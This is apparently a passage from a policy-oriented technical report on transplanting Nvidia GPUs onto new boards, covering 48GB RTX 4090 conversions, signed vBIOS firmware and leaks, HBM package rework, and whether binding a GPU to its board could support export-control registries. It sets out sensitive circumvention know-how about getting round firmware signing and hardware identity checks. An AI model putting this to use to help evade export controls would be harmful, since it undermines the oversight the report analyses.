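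The origin of the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 board is disputed. Tom's Hardware thought the one in the Russian teardown might be a modified RTX 3090 board, since the RTX 3090 also has memory on both sides, but said it was hard to be certain. UNIKO's Hardware (2025), which compared several of the boards in Chinese teardown videos, thinks the designers started from two existing blower versions of the ordinary RTX 4090 and from the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's 48-gigabyte professional card. The 48-gigabyte boards came in two main layouts, which matched those of the blower cards. The RTX 3090 also lacks the 1.2-volt supply that the RTX 4090 needs, and has a power supply line that the RTX 4090 doesn't. The designers seem to have strengthened the power supply as well, because the converted card draws up to 450 watts and the RTX 6000 Ada about 300. UNIKO's account is more convincing because it rests on several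 boards and their wiring, while the resemblance to an RTX 3090 could come just from having memory on both sides.

A board has to match its GPU closely. Before the RTX 4090 came out, Tom's Hardware passed on a report that its GPU had the same contact layout as the RTX 3090 Ti's, so card makers could adapt their old boards. Wccftech later described overclockers who based a custom RTX 4090 on an RTX 3090 Ti board and had to handle small differences in memory settings and power supply. But a matching contact layout is not enough. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes an RTX 3000-series GPU soldered to an unmodified RTX 4090 board. The card couldn't work because the GPU and board are wired differently.

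A board design that works for one GPU works for every GPU of the same model. The GPU on an MSI RTX 4090 has the same package as the one on a Zotac card, with the same solder balls in the same places. The design is a set of files that describe the copper layers, holes and parts, and any capable board factory can make copies from them. Engineers have to solve the difficult problems only once, such as routing hundreds of fast memory lines without interference, so customers for later batches pay for little more than materials and assembly. The RTX 4090 kit has reached that stage and costs about $142 in China, including the cooler. Engineers have to repeat the design work for a new GPU with a different package.

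### How memory on both sides doubles the capacity

The RTX 4090's GPU has 384 data lines for memory, and each of the retail card's 12 memory chips uses 32 of them.

The new board has a second chip on the back for each one on the front. The two chips in a pair share the 32 lines, with 16 lines each. This arrangement, known as clamshell mode, uses the same number of lines for twice as many chips:

24 chips × 16 lines = 384 lines

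The capacity therefore doubles from 24 to 48 gigabytes, so the buyer can load a larger AI model, but the memory is no faster. Each line carries about 21 gigabits per second, so 384 lines carry 384 × 21 / 8 = 1,008 gigabytes per second, whether the card has 12 chips or 24. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* reports a consistent reading of just over 1 terabyte per second for a converted card.

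A retail board has no places for memory chips on the back, and firmware can't add them. A repairer named Gomes and his team loaded firmware for the 48-gigabyte version onto a standard RTX 4090. The card then reported 48 gigabytes, but according to Tom's Hardware, the team expected it to crash if anything tried to use more than the 24 it actually had.

The chips on the back are also harder to cool because the main cooler is on the front. The card in the Russian teardown had good thermal pads and a metal plate for them, but other converted cards have much less cooling on the back.

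### A technician with a kit, and a factory

The Russian technician VIK-on showed that one person can move a GPU to a new board with few resources. According to Tom's Hardware, VIK-on took the GPU and its 12 memory chips off an MSI RTX 4090 and soldered them to a board from the $142 kit. The kit's manufacturer had already fitted most of the small parts, which left only the GPU and the memory to solder. The other 12 memory chips came from broken cards and cost nothing. Buying them would cost about $24 each, bringing the upgrade to about $430 (142 + 12 × 24), not counting the donor card.

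The sum also leaves out labour and tools, and Tom's Hardware gives no price for the soldering equipment. In a forum thread that AngleOff66 started about the Gamers Nexus film, a poster who repairs circuit boards wrote that anyone with the right tools and training could do the job, but the tools weren't cheap and the market was too small to make it worthwhile. Harper, in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, calls VIK-on's conversion "high-risk" and credits its success to experience. Harper also gives a slightly different account, in which the board came from Chinese modders through the Russian classifieds site Avito with the firmware already installed. In both accounts, the GPU worked on a board that Nvidia had never approved.

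CT's line does the same job with much more machinery. According to 3DTested, workers reball the GPUs and memory chips, and placement machines then position every part on the new board to within 15 micrometres, from the capacitors to the power connector. The boards go through nitrogen-filled ovens to keep oxygen away from the hot solder, because surface oxide would stop the solder balls from merging with the solder on the board. TechRadar also reports robotic arms that remove the GPUs and cameras that check the alignment, and Khan describes almost everything as automated.

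The GPU doesn't need a precision of 15 micrometres. Analog Devices allows an error more than ten times as large on a 0.4-millimetre pad, and the surface tension of the solder corrects small errors. The line's main advantage is that every GPU goes onto the same new board through the same oven, so CT can find the right temperatures once and use them for thousands of cards, while a technician working alone has to watch each one. The best settings for removal may still vary, because the donor cards come from several brands with different boards.

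According to heise online, an American repairer known as Tony, who runs the YouTube channel Northwest Repair, did not spot the RTX 3000-series GPU on the RTX 4090 board until it was under a microscope. Tony concluded that only a graphics-card factory could have mounted the chips so neatly. Cruder work leaves a board discoloured by heat or chips held down with glue. But a smuggler who wants a working GPU doesn't need neat work unless an inspector will open the card.

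Burke told ChinaTalk that he didn't know of a single US shop that modifies graphics memory, whereas the shops he visited in China did it routinely. Repairers elsewhere have the skill too, such as VIK-on in Russia and Tony in the United States, but China also has a supply of ready-made boards and enough customers to keep its shops in practice. An identity stored on a gaming card's board would therefore be vulnerable to thousands of ordinary repairers as well as to factories like CT.

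### Repairs that went badly

Tony's videos are a useful correction to CT's because they include the failures. They come from a repair shop, so nearly every card in them was already broken when it arrived.

The hardest job on record was a board transplant, described in Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic*. Tony had an RTX 4080 Super with a working GPU but a board beyond repair. He replaced the board with one from China for an ordinary RTX 4080, which had warped badly when somebody stripped it. He flattened it with weights over a heating plate, then soldered on the GPU, memory and firmware chip from the old card.

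The card didn't start. Tony lifted the GPU, found one solder ball much larger than the rest, and reballed it. The card still didn't start, and two data lines had no connection to the GPU. When Tony removed the GPU again, he found that its balls had not touched the board at two corners, because the board was warped and its middle was higher than its corners. Putting more weights on the GPU didn't help. Finally, Tony pressed down the area around two memory chips, and after more attempts the card worked.

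By a rough count from the article, the solder under that GPU melted at least seven times on Tony's bench, on top of its original assembly. That is far beyond the limit of three, but the GPU still worked. All the trouble came from the board, and a new one would probably have avoided most of it, so this case makes a conversion look harder than it is for a workshop with flat boards.

The warping also matters for identity transplants, which work only if the old board still responds after the GPU is removed. Tom's Hardware describes such warping as very common among boards stripped in China. Tony asked the workshops there to find a gentler method, but they have had little reason to, since the board is waste to them. This warped board did eventually work again, so rough removal doesn't necessarily destroy a board's circuits.

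In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, the GPU went back onto its original board. Tony, the repairer, first reballed a memory chip, and the card started but soon disconnected from the computer. He then reballed the GPU, after which the same memory chip caused a short circuit, probably because of the extra heat. He replaced the chip, but the heating had apparently also widened the crack in the board, and the card needed three jumper wires before it passed its stress tests. The GPU was unharmed by its own reballing, but the heat endangered the parts around it. Moving a GPU to a new board doesn't entirely remove that danger, because the memory has to be heated too.

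Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes a converted 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 that could not be saved. A customer sent it to Tony after trying to fix it by feeding 21 volts into the board. A transistor in the power supply had failed and let 12 volts through to memory chips built for less than 2. Several of the chips were dead, and the GPU was damaged too. The article's headline gives broken traces inside the board as the cause, but its text gives the transistor. Tony also found cheap power parts and a flimsy bracket over the memory on the back, and later called 48-gigabyte cards unreliable.

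Nothing in the account points to the solder joints under the GPU, so it is not evidence of a bad transplant. No one can tell how much damage the owner did, either. The account fits Burke's remark to ChinaTalk that GPUs are "super resilient" and that the part that fails usually costs three cents. But the failure of such a part can also destroy the GPU, so a workshop that saves money on the new board puts the GPU at risk long after the soldering has succeeded.

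### The missing success rate

Nobody seems to have published a measured yield (the share of GPUs that still work after a transplant), and individual repairers show only single cards. The closest thing to a field report is in Khan's article on the RTX 5090's availability, where an unnamed company says it has deployed nearly a thousand RTX 5090s and RTX 4090s without a melted power connector. That claim covers only connector failures and leaves out cards that failed before delivery.

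Prices give a rough lower limit on how often transplants succeed. Tom's Hardware put the cost of an upgrade, including a donor RTX 4090 bought at launch price, at $2,029, and the finished card's selling price at about $3,320. If every failure were a total loss, a workshop would break even when 2,029 / 3,320, or about 61%, of its transplants succeeded. A donor card at $2,500 would raise the break-even rate to 88%, and labour and equipment would raise it further. These are one article's prices for one model, but a trade that has lasted for years is unlikely to be losing half its GPUs.

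A failed attempt is also seldom a total loss. If a joint is open, the technician can lift the GPU, reball it and try again, as Tony did. If the new board is faulty, another costs $142. Even if fairly few GPUs work at the first attempt, the share that eventually work could therefore be high, and that share matters most to a smuggler with a valuable chip.

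## Why is firmware a tighter limit than soldering?

A GPU moved to a new board may not start even if every solder joint is sound. At power-on it has to load the vBIOS, which is firmware stored in a small memory chip on the board. The vBIOS holds the settings for voltage, clock speeds, fans and memory. A workshop can write any file to that chip, but the GPU is designed to run only a file that carries Nvidia's signature and matches the GPU's model. The file also has to describe the memory the workshop fitted.

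Soldering skill doesn't help with the signature, because only Nvidia can sign a vBIOS. Soldering adds some cost and risk to each card, but firmware can rule out a conversion until somebody obtains the right file. After that, firmware is hardly an obstacle, because the file is free to copy and can serve every card of a model.

### What happens when the card starts

Signing depends on a pair of keys. In the usual design, the manufacturer runs the firmware file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short number, and uses a private key to compute a signature from that number. The GPU holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. When the card starts, the GPU recalculates the number from the file on the board and checks it against the signature. If somebody has changed even one setting, the number changes and the check fails.

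According to TechPowerUp (2023), Nvidia GPUs since the GeForce 900 series have had an on-die security processor that stops them from starting with unauthorised firmware. Moving the die to another board therefore leaves the old board's firmware behind but keeps this check in place.

A valid signature proves that Nvidia approved a file, but not that the file suits a particular card. To check that, Tom's Hardware explains, the firmware compares the device ID it requires with the one embedded in the chip. The firmware file in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 24 GB BIOS* (2023) contains the numbers 10DE, for Nvidia, and 2684, for the RTX 4090. Other RTX 4090s have the same pair, so Tom's Hardware is misleading when it calls the ID unique to each graphics card, and a registry couldn't use it to tell two RTX 4090s apart.

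The device ID does restrict the workshops, though. The 48-gigabyte RTX 6000 Ada has the same type of die as the RTX 4090, so Nvidia already had signed firmware for that amount of memory. But the two cards have different device IDs, so a workshop can't simply copy the RTX 6000 Ada's firmware onto a converted RTX 4090.

The last requirement concerns the memory. Strap resistors are tiny parts on the board that connect certain GPU pins to a high or low voltage. The GPU reads the pins as a code of ones and zeros, which selects an entry from a list of memory types in the vBIOS. Three pins, for example, would give eight codes. Card makers can then use one vBIOS for boards with memory from several suppliers.

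If the code is wrong, the GPU doesn't use the memory correctly, however good the soldering is. In the TechPowerUp forum thread *rtx 2060 double vram mod gigabyte*, a user replaced the 1-gigabyte chips on an RTX 2060 with 2-gigabyte ones. The card worked but still reported 6 gigabytes instead of 12, because the user didn't know which parts to change on that board.

Even a card that starts may not do everything. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti* describes leaked firmware confirming that Nvidia and its partners developed a 20-gigabyte version of the card, which they never released. Some of these cards still reached shops in Russia. PC Gamer's *The 20GB Nvidia RTX 3080 Ti we could have had* reports that a YouTuber got one to mine cryptocurrency but not to run games, because Nvidia didn't officially support the model. The 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 did not have this problem and ran with the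 ordinary drivers.

### A 22-gigabyte card that anyone can order

The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, has 11 memory chips of 1 gigabyte each. Replacing them with 2-gigabyte chips gives 22 gigabytes, and the GPU stays on its original board. The conversion is therefore not evidence about transplants, but it allows the difficulty of the firmware to be judged separately from the difficulty of moving a GPU.

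Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti Can Be Modded to Support 22GB* calls fitting the chips "a fairly easy task" for someone with the skill and a professional soldering station. Finding suitable firmware was harder. Nvidia had never sold a 22-gigabyte version, though its Quadro RTX 8000 used the same type of die with 48 gigabytes. The Russian technician VIK-on solved the problem by changing the strap resistors. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti could be modded to have double the VRAM* reports that in an early test he changed only the strap setting, because he couldn't get the larger chips during a component shortage. He later fitted the chips, and the card worked.

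By July 2026 a repair business called GPU Solutions was openly selling the upgrade. Nasir's *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM* (2026) reports that it also supplies the firmware. Dexter's *Увеличение памяти видеокарт ставят на поток* (2026) reports that the company also offers a 16-gigabyte RTX 3070, and describes the service as mass production of what individual enthusiasts used to do. A Japanese shop charged $282 for the same upgrade to the RTX 2080 Ti, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*. TechSpot's *The 22GB GeForce RTX 2080 Ti mod* (2026) reports that the German magazine PC Games Hardware tested a 22-gigabyte card lent by a reader.

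Firmware no longer limits rework on this GPU model. Customers pay for memory chips and an hour or two of labor, and the workshop supplies the firmware file as part of the job.

### The leak behind the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090

Tom's Hardware reported that VIK-on's converted RTX 4090 ran on "leaked, modified firmware". It also reported a slightly different explanation from the Russian YouTuber who took apart a finished 48-gigabyte card. He said modders could use internal Nvidia tools, which hackers had obtained in a breach, to change a card's memory settings without invalidating the signature.

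The word "modified" is puzzling, since a modified file should fail the signature check. In 2023 TechPowerUp reported that new tools could bypass that check only on cards up to the RTX 20 series. On the RTX 4090 they could bypass only the check that a signed file belonged to the right brand of card. An anonymous commenter on the story at OSnews argued that nobody had broken the signing at all, since cards of one generation share a signing key and the tools merely loaded a genuine file onto the wrong card. The comment contradicts TechPowerUp on the older cards but agrees with it on the RTX 4090.

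Perhaps Nvidia had signed a 48-gigabyte version for its own tests and the file leaked, or perhaps the stolen tools change settings that the signature doesn't cover. No published account settles this. Either way, the workshops relied on a leak from Nvidia and did not have to break the signature. One leak was enough for the whole trade, since a supplier could install the file on a batch of boards before selling them, as Harper reports the supplier of VIK-on's board did.

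### The RTX 5080 and the missing signature

The RTX 5080 would be the clearest example of the firmware limit if the reports about it agreed. It has 16 gigabytes of memory, and a board with memory chips on both sides, like that of the converted RTX 4090, would double that to 32.

Shortly before the CES trade show in January 2026, TechRadar's *There's still no sign of the Nvidia RTX 5080 32GB despite rumors* repeated a claim by UNIKO's Hardware that Nvidia had supposedly planned a 32-gigabyte RTX 5080 for cloud gaming and that the card's firmware had leaked. Nvidia had apparently not signed the leaked version, so a card with it would not start. If so, a workshop with the GPU, the board, the memory and a file with the right settings still could not have made a card it could sell.

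The December 2025 3DTested article *modders have figured out how to slap 32gb of vram* reports a Chinese repair technician's claim that such conversions already worked, but the technician didn't explain how. Dexter's *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (September 2026) lists the 32-gigabyte RTX 5080 among existing conversions, but only in a subheading. Both versions could be true if a signed file appeared later, or if the technician had a different file from the one UNIKO's Hardware knew about. Without a teardown or an independent test, the card's existence and its value as an example are uncertain.

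### The RTX 5090 with a professional card's memory

In November 2026 another 96-gigabyte RTX 5090 appeared on the second-hand marketplace Goofish, inside a complete PC for business customers. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) gives more detail than the earlier Alibaba listing did. The GPU is marked GB202-300-A1, with a date code for the 32nd week of 2025, and the card has 16 Samsung memory chips of 3 gigabytes each. Those chips total only 48 gigabytes, so another 16 chips would have to be on the back of the board.

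VIK-on thinks the card is based on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, which has 96 gigabytes from the factory. This could mean a workshop put an RTX 5090's GPU on a professional board. It could also mean the whole card is a professional one under another name, although that would be an odd thing to do with a card that HardverFokusz.hu prices at €16,500 or more.

A buyer could tell the two apart by checking the number of active cores. heise online's *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell* lists 24,064 for the professional card and 21,760 for the RTX 5090, though both use the same type of die. If the Goofish card has 21,760, somebody has obtained firmware that makes an RTX 5090's GPU work with three times its normal memory, but if it has 24,064, it needed no special firmware. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a card with 21,760 cores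 and 84 gigabytes in September 2026, so Nvidia has firmware for a similar combination. As with the RTX 6000 Ada, a workshop would still have to deal with the device ID.

### Did the firmware always come first?

A converted card must have suitable firmware to work, so a working card alone doesn't show whether the workshop had to wait for a leak. A better test is whether conversions appear only where Nvidia had already combined the same type of die with the same amount of memory, since Nvidia would then have written firmware for that combination.

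| Conversion | Nvidia card with the same type of die and at least as much memory | Evidence that the conversion works |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Super, 16 GB | Quadro RTX 5000, 16 GB | Game tests |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 22 GB | Quadro RTX 8000, 48 GB | Commercial service and a magazine's test |
| RTX 3070 Ti, 16 GB | RTX A4000, 16 GB | One modder's card |
| RTX 4080 Super, 32 GB | None known | Reports of cards in China |
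| RTX 4090, 48 GB | RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | Teardown and tests |
| RTX 5080, 32 GB | RTX Pro 4500 Blackwell, 32 GB | Conflicting reports |
| RTX 5090, 96 GB | RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, 96 GB | Sales listings |
| RTX 5090, 128 GB | None | One screenshot |

The best-documented conversions fit the pattern. TweakTown's *Modders upgraded an RTX 2080 Super to 16GB VRAM* (2026) reports game tests in which frame rates rose by nearly 28% in some scenes that needed a lot of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's unreleased RTX 3070 Ti 16GB comes to life* describes a card that Nvidia planned but did not sell. The least credible conversion, the 128-gigabyte RTX 5090, has no official counterpart. According to Mujtaba, its screenshot also shows driver version 550.144.03. That driver series is older than the first one to support the RTX 5090.

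The RTX 4080 Super is the most serious counterexample. Nvidia doesn't appear to have sold any card with the same type of die and 32 gigabytes of memory, yet both Tom's Hardware and TechRadar treat 32-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4080 family as real products in China. Tom's Hardware attributes them to modified firmware. Either an unreleased Nvidia version existed, as one did for the RTX 3080 Ti, or modders can change the settings more than the signature check should allow.

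Other, smaller exceptions come from switching off faulty memory channels, which repairers learned to do in the RTX 20 era. This produced cards such as a 20-gigabyte RTX 3090 and a 6-gigabyte RTX 3070 Ti. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 with custom BIOS* also describes a 12-gigabyte configuration. Nvidia didn't sell those cards with those amounts, but using less of the existing memory is easier than adding more. The 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Ti is also a partial exception, since its exact capacity was new, although firmware for 2-gigabyte chips on that type of die already existed.

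The pattern also has explanations other than firmware. A professional card shows that the die can handle the memory, and it gives board designers a layout to copy. A lack of memory chips would have stopped the 128-gigabyte card before firmware signing became an issue. The record therefore shows only that workshops have mostly followed combinations Nvidia had already built, and that the firmware came from Nvidia in the one conversion for which its origin is reported in any detail. This is not enough to establish that a card can't be built without Nvidia's firmware.

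The firmware limit has since loosened. *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) and *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, October 2026) report that modders found a firmware weakness in those older cards and used it to remove a limit on their AI performance. *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* (TechSpot, 2026) describes tools that run an altered vBIOS on the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series. Neither development has yet led to a confirmed new memory size, but workshops may no longer have to wait for Nvidia's files to leak.

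### The board that nobody checked

Despite these checks, the GPUs don't seem to have required one particular board. VIK-on's GPU came from an MSI card and worked on an unbranded Chinese board with firmware that had never been on the MSI card. The RTX 3070 Ti in the table worked on a board made for a different model, the RTX 3070. If either GPU had stored its original board's serial number and required a match, it would not have started.

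Cards do check the type of board to some extent. Club386's *This Modder gave their Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 a 200W power boost* reports that a forum user installed the firmware of one Asus RTX 5090 model on another to raise its power limit from 600 to 800 watts. It worked only after he moved a resistor. The resistor's position can distinguish two board designs, but it is the same on every board of one design, so it can't identify a single unit.

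Nvidia had little reason to make a gaming GPU work only on its original board, because repairers can save a good GPU from a dead board by moving it to another. GPUs work on new boards because Nvidia left out a check for the original one, but this isn't evidence that a manufacturer would find such a check hard to add.

### What binding would add

A manufacturer that puts the identity key in a security chip on the board could bind the GPU to it by permanently recording the security chip's public key in the GPU at the factory. Each time the card starts, the GPU would send the security chip a random number, check the signed reply, and stop if the reply is missing or comes from a different security chip. If a workshop then moved the GPU to a new board, it would not run, however good the soldering.

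But the comparison is a step in the GPU's firmware, and anyone who can run firmware without that step has removed the binding. The signature check is meant to prevent this, but the discoveries of October 2026 show how it can fail on cards people have owned for years. A manufacturer can fix such a flaw in new chips, but some flaws are in circuits, which updates can't change. People can sometimes get around permanent records in the chip too. *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, reported that someone had undone limits Nvidia set with fuses in a data-centre GPU sold for mining.

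Genuine firmware can also get around binding. If the manufacturer adds binding in an update, older files without it still have valid signatures, so the GPU also has to reject old versions. Boards fail more often than GPUs, so the manufacturer's own repair centres would need a way to pair a GPU with a new board. If they used a signed service file that worked on every card, one leak would undo the binding for the whole model, much as one leak seems to have supplied the firmware for the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090s. A leaked permission signed for a single GPU would affect only that GPU, but every repair would then need the manufacturer's approval.

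Binding also has to work in the other direction. The security chip should stop answering the landmarks once its GPU is gone, so that the registry can detect a missing chip even if somebody has defeated the check in the GPU. The security chip therefore has to recognise its own GPU, and it can't use the device ID because every GPU of the model has the same one. The GPU would need its own secret on the die, but it could then sign the landmarks' random numbers itself, without a security chip on the board.

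## Can the workshops move a whole HBM package to another board?

Unsoldering the package of an H100, or of its 2020 predecessor, the A100, moves the processor and the HBM together. That differs from taking the package apart, which workshops in Shenzhen reportedly do by heating it and prying off the HBM, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Someone who wants only the memory can destroy the processor to get it, but moving the package to another board is useful only if the whole package survives.

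A well-equipped workshop could probably move an intact HBM package, because the factory solders it to its board in much the same way as a gaming GPU. But nobody seems to have published a case involving an A100, an H100 or a similar chip.

### Modules that come off with a screwdriver

Nvidia sells these GPUs as PCIe cards, which slide into a slot like gaming cards, and as SXM modules, which plug into a carrier known as a baseboard. It calls a baseboard with its modules an HGX system.

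A module can be moved to another server without soldering. In Dell's instructions for replacing a failed H100, the technician pulls out the tray with the GPUs, lifts a plastic cover off the heatsink and releases the module with a Torx screwdriver. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 /H200 GPU and heat sink module* requires a trained technician, a second person and a lift that can carry 181 kilograms. The lift is presumably for the server, since a module weighs only a few kilograms.

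Technicians can also remove the baseboard. Sixteen screws hold the A100 baseboard in one Dell server, and the replacement comes with eight new GPUs attached. Dell tells technicians not to remove any GPUs from the baseboard, but this seems to be a service rule rather than a physical limit. Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* has technicians take off every GPU module first. Its tool list includes a jig for the B200, so that newer GPU also comes as a module.

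An identity stored in the server or on the baseboard is therefore easy to leave behind. Dell's *How to replace the GPU Base board on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) also includes removing and refitting a separate card, the HMC, which holds a management controller. If the identity were stored on that card, a screwdriver would be enough to separate it from the baseboard too.

Honest data centres also separate GPUs from baseboards whenever they replace a broken part. If a registry paired each GPU with a baseboard, these repairs would cause many mismatches, so a regulator could not treat every mismatch as a sign of smuggling.

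An identity on the module's own board is better protected because it stays with the GPU when the module is moved to another server. Somebody has to unsolder the package to separate the two. The same is true of an identity on the board of a PCIe card, and these cards matter because they are easier to smuggle. Vinci Chow, who runs GPU servers for the economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Gamers Nexus that most vendors recommended PCIe cards because a full HGX system was so difficult to bring in.

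### What makes the package harder to unsolder

HBM packages are very large. The blog of the circuit-board company NextPCB puts the H100 module's package at about 66 millimetres square, though this figure is not from Nvidia. The same blog says the A100 has a simpler package without an interposer. That appears to be a mistake, because the market-research firm Yole Group took an A100 apart and lists HBM2 stacks and the chipmaker TSMC's CoWoS process, which puts the processor and memory on an interposer. The A100 therefore presents the same difficulties as the H100.

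A large package warps more because its materials expand by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree, and a typical resin-and-copper substrate by about 15 millionths. Over a length of 50 millimetres and a rise of 220 degrees, that gives

silicon: 50 × 220 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.03 millimetres

substrate: 50 × 220 × 0.000015 ≈ 0.17 millimetres

The two are fixed together, so the package bends. The solder balls under it are only around half a millimetre high, and a small bend can lift some of them off their pads. Tony of Northwest Repair had this problem with the RTX 4080 Super, although in that case the board had warped. Newer packages are larger still. According to the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB100 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, with nearly twice the die area of the H100's generation.

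The copper layers in the board also draw heat away from the solder. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, by the blogger niconiconi, describes the repair of a CMP 170HX, an Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining card that has the same type of die as the A100 and HBM in the package. To remove even a small chip from the board, niconiconi had to set a hot-air gun to 420 °C and heat the area for two minutes. niconiconi concluded that serious work on parts with solder balls underneath needs a preheater. A factory like CT's has the equipment to heat a whole board, so this would be a bigger obstacle for a technician working alone.

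HBM adds a risk that gaming GPUs don't have. If heat destroys a GDDR chip on an RTX 4090, the workshop can buy another for about $24, but if it destroys an HBM stack, the workshop has to open the package or scrap it. Nobody has published a failure rate for HBM stacks during a transplant. If each stack had, for example, a 2% chance of failing, all five stacks on an H100 would survive in about 90% of attempts (0.98⁵), and all eight on a GB100 in about 85%.

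Nvidia doesn't seem to have published a limit on how many times its HBM packages can be soldered. The closest figure is AMD's limit of three reflows for Vega 10, and moving a package to another board would exceed it.

### Finding another board

A board for a converted RTX 4090 costs about $142 as part of a kit, but nobody appears to sell a similar kit for the A100 or H100. A workshop would have to design a board or take one from another accelerator.

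The mining card may be a cheap source of boards for the 40-gigabyte PCIe version of the A100. niconiconi found that its board was almost, and perhaps fully, identical to that version's. Leaked Nvidia schematics for the A100 matched the mining card's board down to the labels beside the parts, and niconiconi used them to find a dead voltage regulator and get the card working again. In 2023 these mining cards cost $400 to $500 second-hand in China.

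The mining board is not ready for an A100, though. Nvidia left out some of the power parts, the components for linking several GPUs together, and capacitors on most of the lines that connect the card to the computer. A workshop would have to add the missing parts and find suitable firmware. The board doesn't match the 80-gigabyte A100 or the SXM modules at all. No report describes anyone using it for a transplant.

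Boards could also come from factory rejects or from accelerators with dead GPUs, which a busy repair firm would see regularly. Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus told ChinaTalk that factories in China assembled much of the H100 generation. Defective units go into a bin, he said, and what happens to them afterwards is unclear. Boards are scarce, but a workshop with good contacts could probably find a few.

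### Why it should still be possible

Manufacturers mount an accelerator's processor and HBM stacks on an interposer, then attach the interposer to a substrate. NextPCB explains that this finished package then goes onto the circuit board. The memory has therefore already survived soldering temperatures at least once, and repairers know the type of contacts under the package well. A workshop that moves the whole package doesn't have to touch the much finer connections inside it.

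Board makers in China have also soldered HBM packages to boards outside the official product range. According to niconiconi, many of them made an unofficial version of AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card with HBM, during the Ethereum cryptocurrency mining boom. They used the circuit board from AMD's Instinct MI50, a data-centre accelerator with basically the same chip, and left out some of the board's parts. The cards later sold for about $100 in China and came with firmware from AMD's professional version of the Radeon VII.

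This account comes from one blogger, who doesn't say where the GPU packages came from. If they were new, the workshop skipped unsoldering and reballing, the riskiest steps for a package. AMD's chip is also smaller than an H100. Still, the cards are good evidence that soldering an HBM package to a board does not require Nvidia's or AMD's production line.

### The repair trade in A100s and H100s

Chinese repairers already work on large numbers of Nvidia's banned accelerators. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites two Shenzhen firms that do this work. They said that about a dozen small companies offered such repairs, and that their own repairs were mostly of H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

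One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 a month, at about 10% of the GPU's original price. Both firms are anonymous and supplied their own figures, and "up to" may describe a very good month.

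Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and some in China have been running around the clock for years. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there, which creates demand for other repairers. Nvidia told Reuters that using these products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but that seems inconsistent with one firm repairing hundreds of them a month.

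None of this shows that the firms unsolder GPU packages. Reuters lists software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit-board and GPU memory faults, and replacement of broken parts. A technician can do most of this with the package still in place. Memory repair might be the exception because an H100's memory is inside the package, but the article doesn't say what the firms do about a bad stack. They may only diagnose the fault, or change settings so that the GPU avoids the damaged part.

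Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* says the jobs range from "solder-reflow work to HBM replacement". But its only cited source is Reuters, and the Reuters article mentions neither, so this detail may be a guess.

Documented repairs of HBM cards are much more modest. 3DTested's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes how Tony fixed an H200, the H100's successor, after somebody bent the pins in its power connector. He replaced four small pins, soldered them in the wrong order, and then bypassed them by disconnecting a resistor. He returned the card without a full test, and the customer later confirmed that it worked. The GPU package stayed on its board, as it did in niconiconi's repair of the mining card.

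One company does advertise package rework. Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair* offers to reflow or reball H100s and H200s at a workshop in Japan for $2,000 to $8,000, with a 90-day warranty. The company is registered in Hong Kong and says it gets parts through suppliers in China. It turns away packages with cracked substrates, which new solder balls can't mend.

However, the advertisement describes no completed job, and whoever wrote it may not know the work well. The company claims to replace individual HBM stacks by "BGA rework", which usually means work on solder balls like those under a package, but HBM stacks sit on much smaller contacts inside the package. The advertisement also promises repairs without "board swaps", which makes it even weaker evidence for board transplants.

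### The closest thing to a transplant

Chow showed Gamers Nexus a group of A100s that his department had bought before the export ban, and mentioned that one of them was "modified from SXM". A working GPU from an SXM module had apparently been adapted to fit an ordinary server, but the film doesn't make clear how. Somebody may have unsoldered the package and put it on the board of a PCIe card, which would be the transplant in question. Or they may have plugged the whole module into an adapter with the right socket, which takes no soldering.

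Burke later told ChinaTalk that one of the university's accelerators appeared to have been put together from parts of defective units or spares. He may have meant the same card. If so, a transplant is somewhat more likely, because a plain adapter would not need parts from several units. But "parts" could also mean a cooler and a few power components. A photograph of the board under the cooler would probably show whether the package had been transplanted.

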